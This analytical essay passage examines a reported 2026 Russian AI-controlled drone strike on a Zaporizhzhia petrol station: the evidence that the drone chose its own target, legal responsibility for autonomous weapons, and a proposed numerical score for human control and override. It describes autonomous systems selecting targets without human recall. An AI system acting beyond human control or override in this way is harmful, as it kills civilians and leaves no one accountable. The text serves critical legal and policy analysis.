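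It is also uncertain how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. The investigators examined its wreckage along with that of other drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of this drone doesn't appear in the Times article. The reporters saw two unexploded drones, each containing an Nvidia module. Meduza's wording suggests that these came from the same attack, while Rzeczpospolita says they came from earlier ones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the modules were in the wreckage of "other Russian drones". The drones were probably built alike, but this is an inference.

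Even if they were, the code shows only what the software could do. The investigators guess from the code and the direction of flight that the drone was heading for propane tanks, and they think it failed to get around the building. If so, the software never chose the wall it hit. The drone's last images would settle this, but the explosion probably destroyed them. Ukrainian engineers could still run the recovered software on footage of the same approach and publish what it selects.

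Other reports make the conclusion more plausible. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as Flash, as saying that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniya drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Rzeczpospolita's report includes a condition that The Insider omits, which is that the findings must first be confirmed.

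Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target, according to Outlook India, and no detailed Russian denial seems to have appeared. Nobody outside Russia is publicly known to have the order, the limits or the name of the person who approved the flight. If the fatal drone had no antenna, though, nobody could have changed its assignment or recalled it after launch, which answers two of the investigator's questions.

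The phrase "fully autonomous" can make people seem less involved in this attack than they were. According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and the software then chose which part of the station to hit. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the operators had arguably selected the target by picking the station, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the operators gave the drone only an area and a list of object types, it was autonomous.

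On either reading, someone decided to send explosives at a petrol station in a city, and someone trained the software to look for propane tanks, which are normally civilian objects. The station could have been a lawful target if an army was using it, but there appears to be no public evidence of that.

### Who can be held responsible

The people involved are responsible in different ways. An operator who intentionally attacks civilians commits a war crime, and some courts have held that reckless attacks count too. But an operator who launches an approved weapon on an apparently lawful order, with no reason to expect civilians, has probably committed no crime.

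Commanders are responsible for what they order, and for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

Developers are further from the attack. Prosecutors could charge an engineer who knowingly helped to commit a crime, and victims could sue over a defect, but American courts often protect contractors who built what the government specified. Companies that make general-purpose parts are even further from the attack. Nvidia said it doesn't sell its modules in Russia and can't track each one after it reaches resellers, according to The Insider.

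The state is, in principle, the easiest party to hold responsible. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, cite Article 4 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, drafted by a UN commission of lawyers. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state, whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

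The test for holding a state responsible is stricter when a militia launches the weapon. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Nicaraguan Contras, although it had financed and equipped them and helped to select their targets. To be responsible for their violations, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

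### Whether a gap can open between them

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over the actions of a learning machine to take the blame for them. He called this the responsibility gap, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007.

The argument is strongest when nobody has been careless. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and an enemy soldier sees this and shoots him anyway, a court can convict the shooter of a war crime. Suppose instead that an autonomous drone kills him. Its designers had warned that it sometimes failed to recognise surrender. Reviewers had approved it only for places where surrender was unlikely, the commander had chosen such a place, and the operator had followed the commander's order.

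None of these people intended to kill a man who was surrendering, and punishing the drone would be pointless. Command responsibility doesn't help, because it depends on a subordinate's crime and a machine can't commit one. The killing would have been a crime if a soldier had done it, but it counts as an accident because the army used a drone. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has argued on similar grounds that states should be liable for "war torts", since there may be no individual with the intent that a crime requires.

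Defenders of existing law answer that sending the drone was a human decision. A commander who knows that a weapon can't recognise surrender, and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender, can be guilty without knowing which soldier it will kill. Superiors who learn of such killings and keep approving the flights can be guilty too. The state may owe compensation even if no court can convict anyone, because its responsibility doesn't generally depend on proving a particular person's criminal intent.

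This reply seems right about most realistic cases. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was not a lawful target, the people who chose it are responsible, whether a pilot or a program steered the final approach. But the reply leaves a gap, because state responsibility requires a breach of some rule, and if everyone took all feasible precautions, the state can argue that there was none. Ordinary weapons leave the same gap when, for example, a missile's fin breaks. Such failures are rare, though, while an army might come to accept a steady rate of mistakes from its software.

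Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language for cyber weapons that would narrow this gap. A state that authorised an autonomous system would be responsible for any harm the system did within its authorisation, whether or not a person had chosen the individual target. The state could avoid responsibility only by showing that it had controlled the system well enough and that the system had acted outside its programmed limits. Putting the burden of proof on the state is sensible, because the state has the records. The exception is harder to defend, because it excuses the state when a weapon exceeds its limits, which is one of the failures people fear most.

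Proof and enforcement are a bigger problem than legal doctrine. The rules on war crimes and state responsibility still apply in the grey areas of weapon autonomy. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article in Help Net Security, overstates the problem when it claims that no rules govern accountability there, but it is right to call for forensic capabilities and the authority to investigate. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, created under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, already exists for such work. However, it needs the consent of the states involved, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

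The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over war crimes in Ukraine, but its prosecutors would have to find out who sent the drone and then get that person to The Hague. The victims' families can more easily start by filing a claim with the register that the Council of Europe set up in 2023 for damage caused by Russia's wrongful acts in Ukraine. A claim there doesn't depend on whether a person or a program picked the target, but registering it is only an early step toward payment.

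A state could make its denials more credible by agreeing in advance that a missing log will count against it. At present, a state's best defence can be to lose the log. Ukraine may also face questions about human control. Meduza cites its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that it is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

### Scoring control

Some researchers want to express human control as a number. Nayak and colleagues offer a score for autonomous cyber weapons. They rate five things from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict what the system will target, whether it can override the system, how much time it has to step in, and whether outsiders can audit the logs. The score is a weighted sum:

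control score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The paper calls these weights illustrative. Override has the largest weight because the authors think European AI law and the ICRC put great importance on being able to stop a system. The authors found no published expert survey that would justify the exact figures.

The pass mark depends on p, the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian:

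pass mark = 0.70 × p + 0.28

The 0.28 is 0.30 × (1 − 1/15), where 15 is an assumed minimum ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. No court has adopted that ratio. The pass mark is 0.875 if p is 85 percent and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian.

The first row of this table is the paper's own example of how the total can mislead. The other two rows apply the same formula to invented systems.

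| System | Understanding | Prediction | Override | Time | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak override, full marks elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| No way to stop it, full marks elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Middling on everything | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first system just passes the 0.875 mark, although the paper's standard for override is about 0.93. A score of 0.60 isn't much better than the 0.50 the paper gives to a system whose stop order depends on a channel that may be unavailable.

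The second system fails at 0.875, but the pass mark falls to 0.70 when p is 60 percent. At 50 percent it is 0.63, so a weapon that nobody can stop would pass comfortably. It could get full marks for time because its users have hours to watch an attack go wrong, even though they have no way to intervene. Someone who saw only the total couldn't tell it apart from the third system, which people can usually stop.

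The paper recognises the problem and recommends checking each of the five scores against its own minimum as well as checking the total. But any system that meets all five minimums will also meet the required total, so checking the total doesn't affect the decision. The sliding pass mark also has a legal problem, because attackers may not knowingly attack an object that is probably civilian, however well they control the weapon.

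The researchers scored eleven documented cyber operations, and none passed. The highest score was 0.66, for a campaign against American infrastructure known as Volt Typhoon. When public reports didn't cover one of the five things being scored, the researchers gave it the lowest score. This biases the results towards their finding that no operation passed, though they say it does the opposite. The finding may still be right, since even the highest score was well below the 0.875 threshold.

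Treating missing information as zero would be a worse mistake in an investigation, because a lack of evidence about control doesn't show that there was none. If the fatal drone in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, it gets 0 for override. The public evidence isn't enough to determine the other four scores, so its total could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70.

An ordinary missile that nobody can call back would also score 0 for override, even if a person had studied its target for a week. Being able to stop an operation matters more in a cyber campaign lasting months than in a missile flight lasting a few minutes, where people exercise most of their control before launch. An investigator could still use the five headings as a checklist, publishing the evidence for each and leaving blank any that have none.
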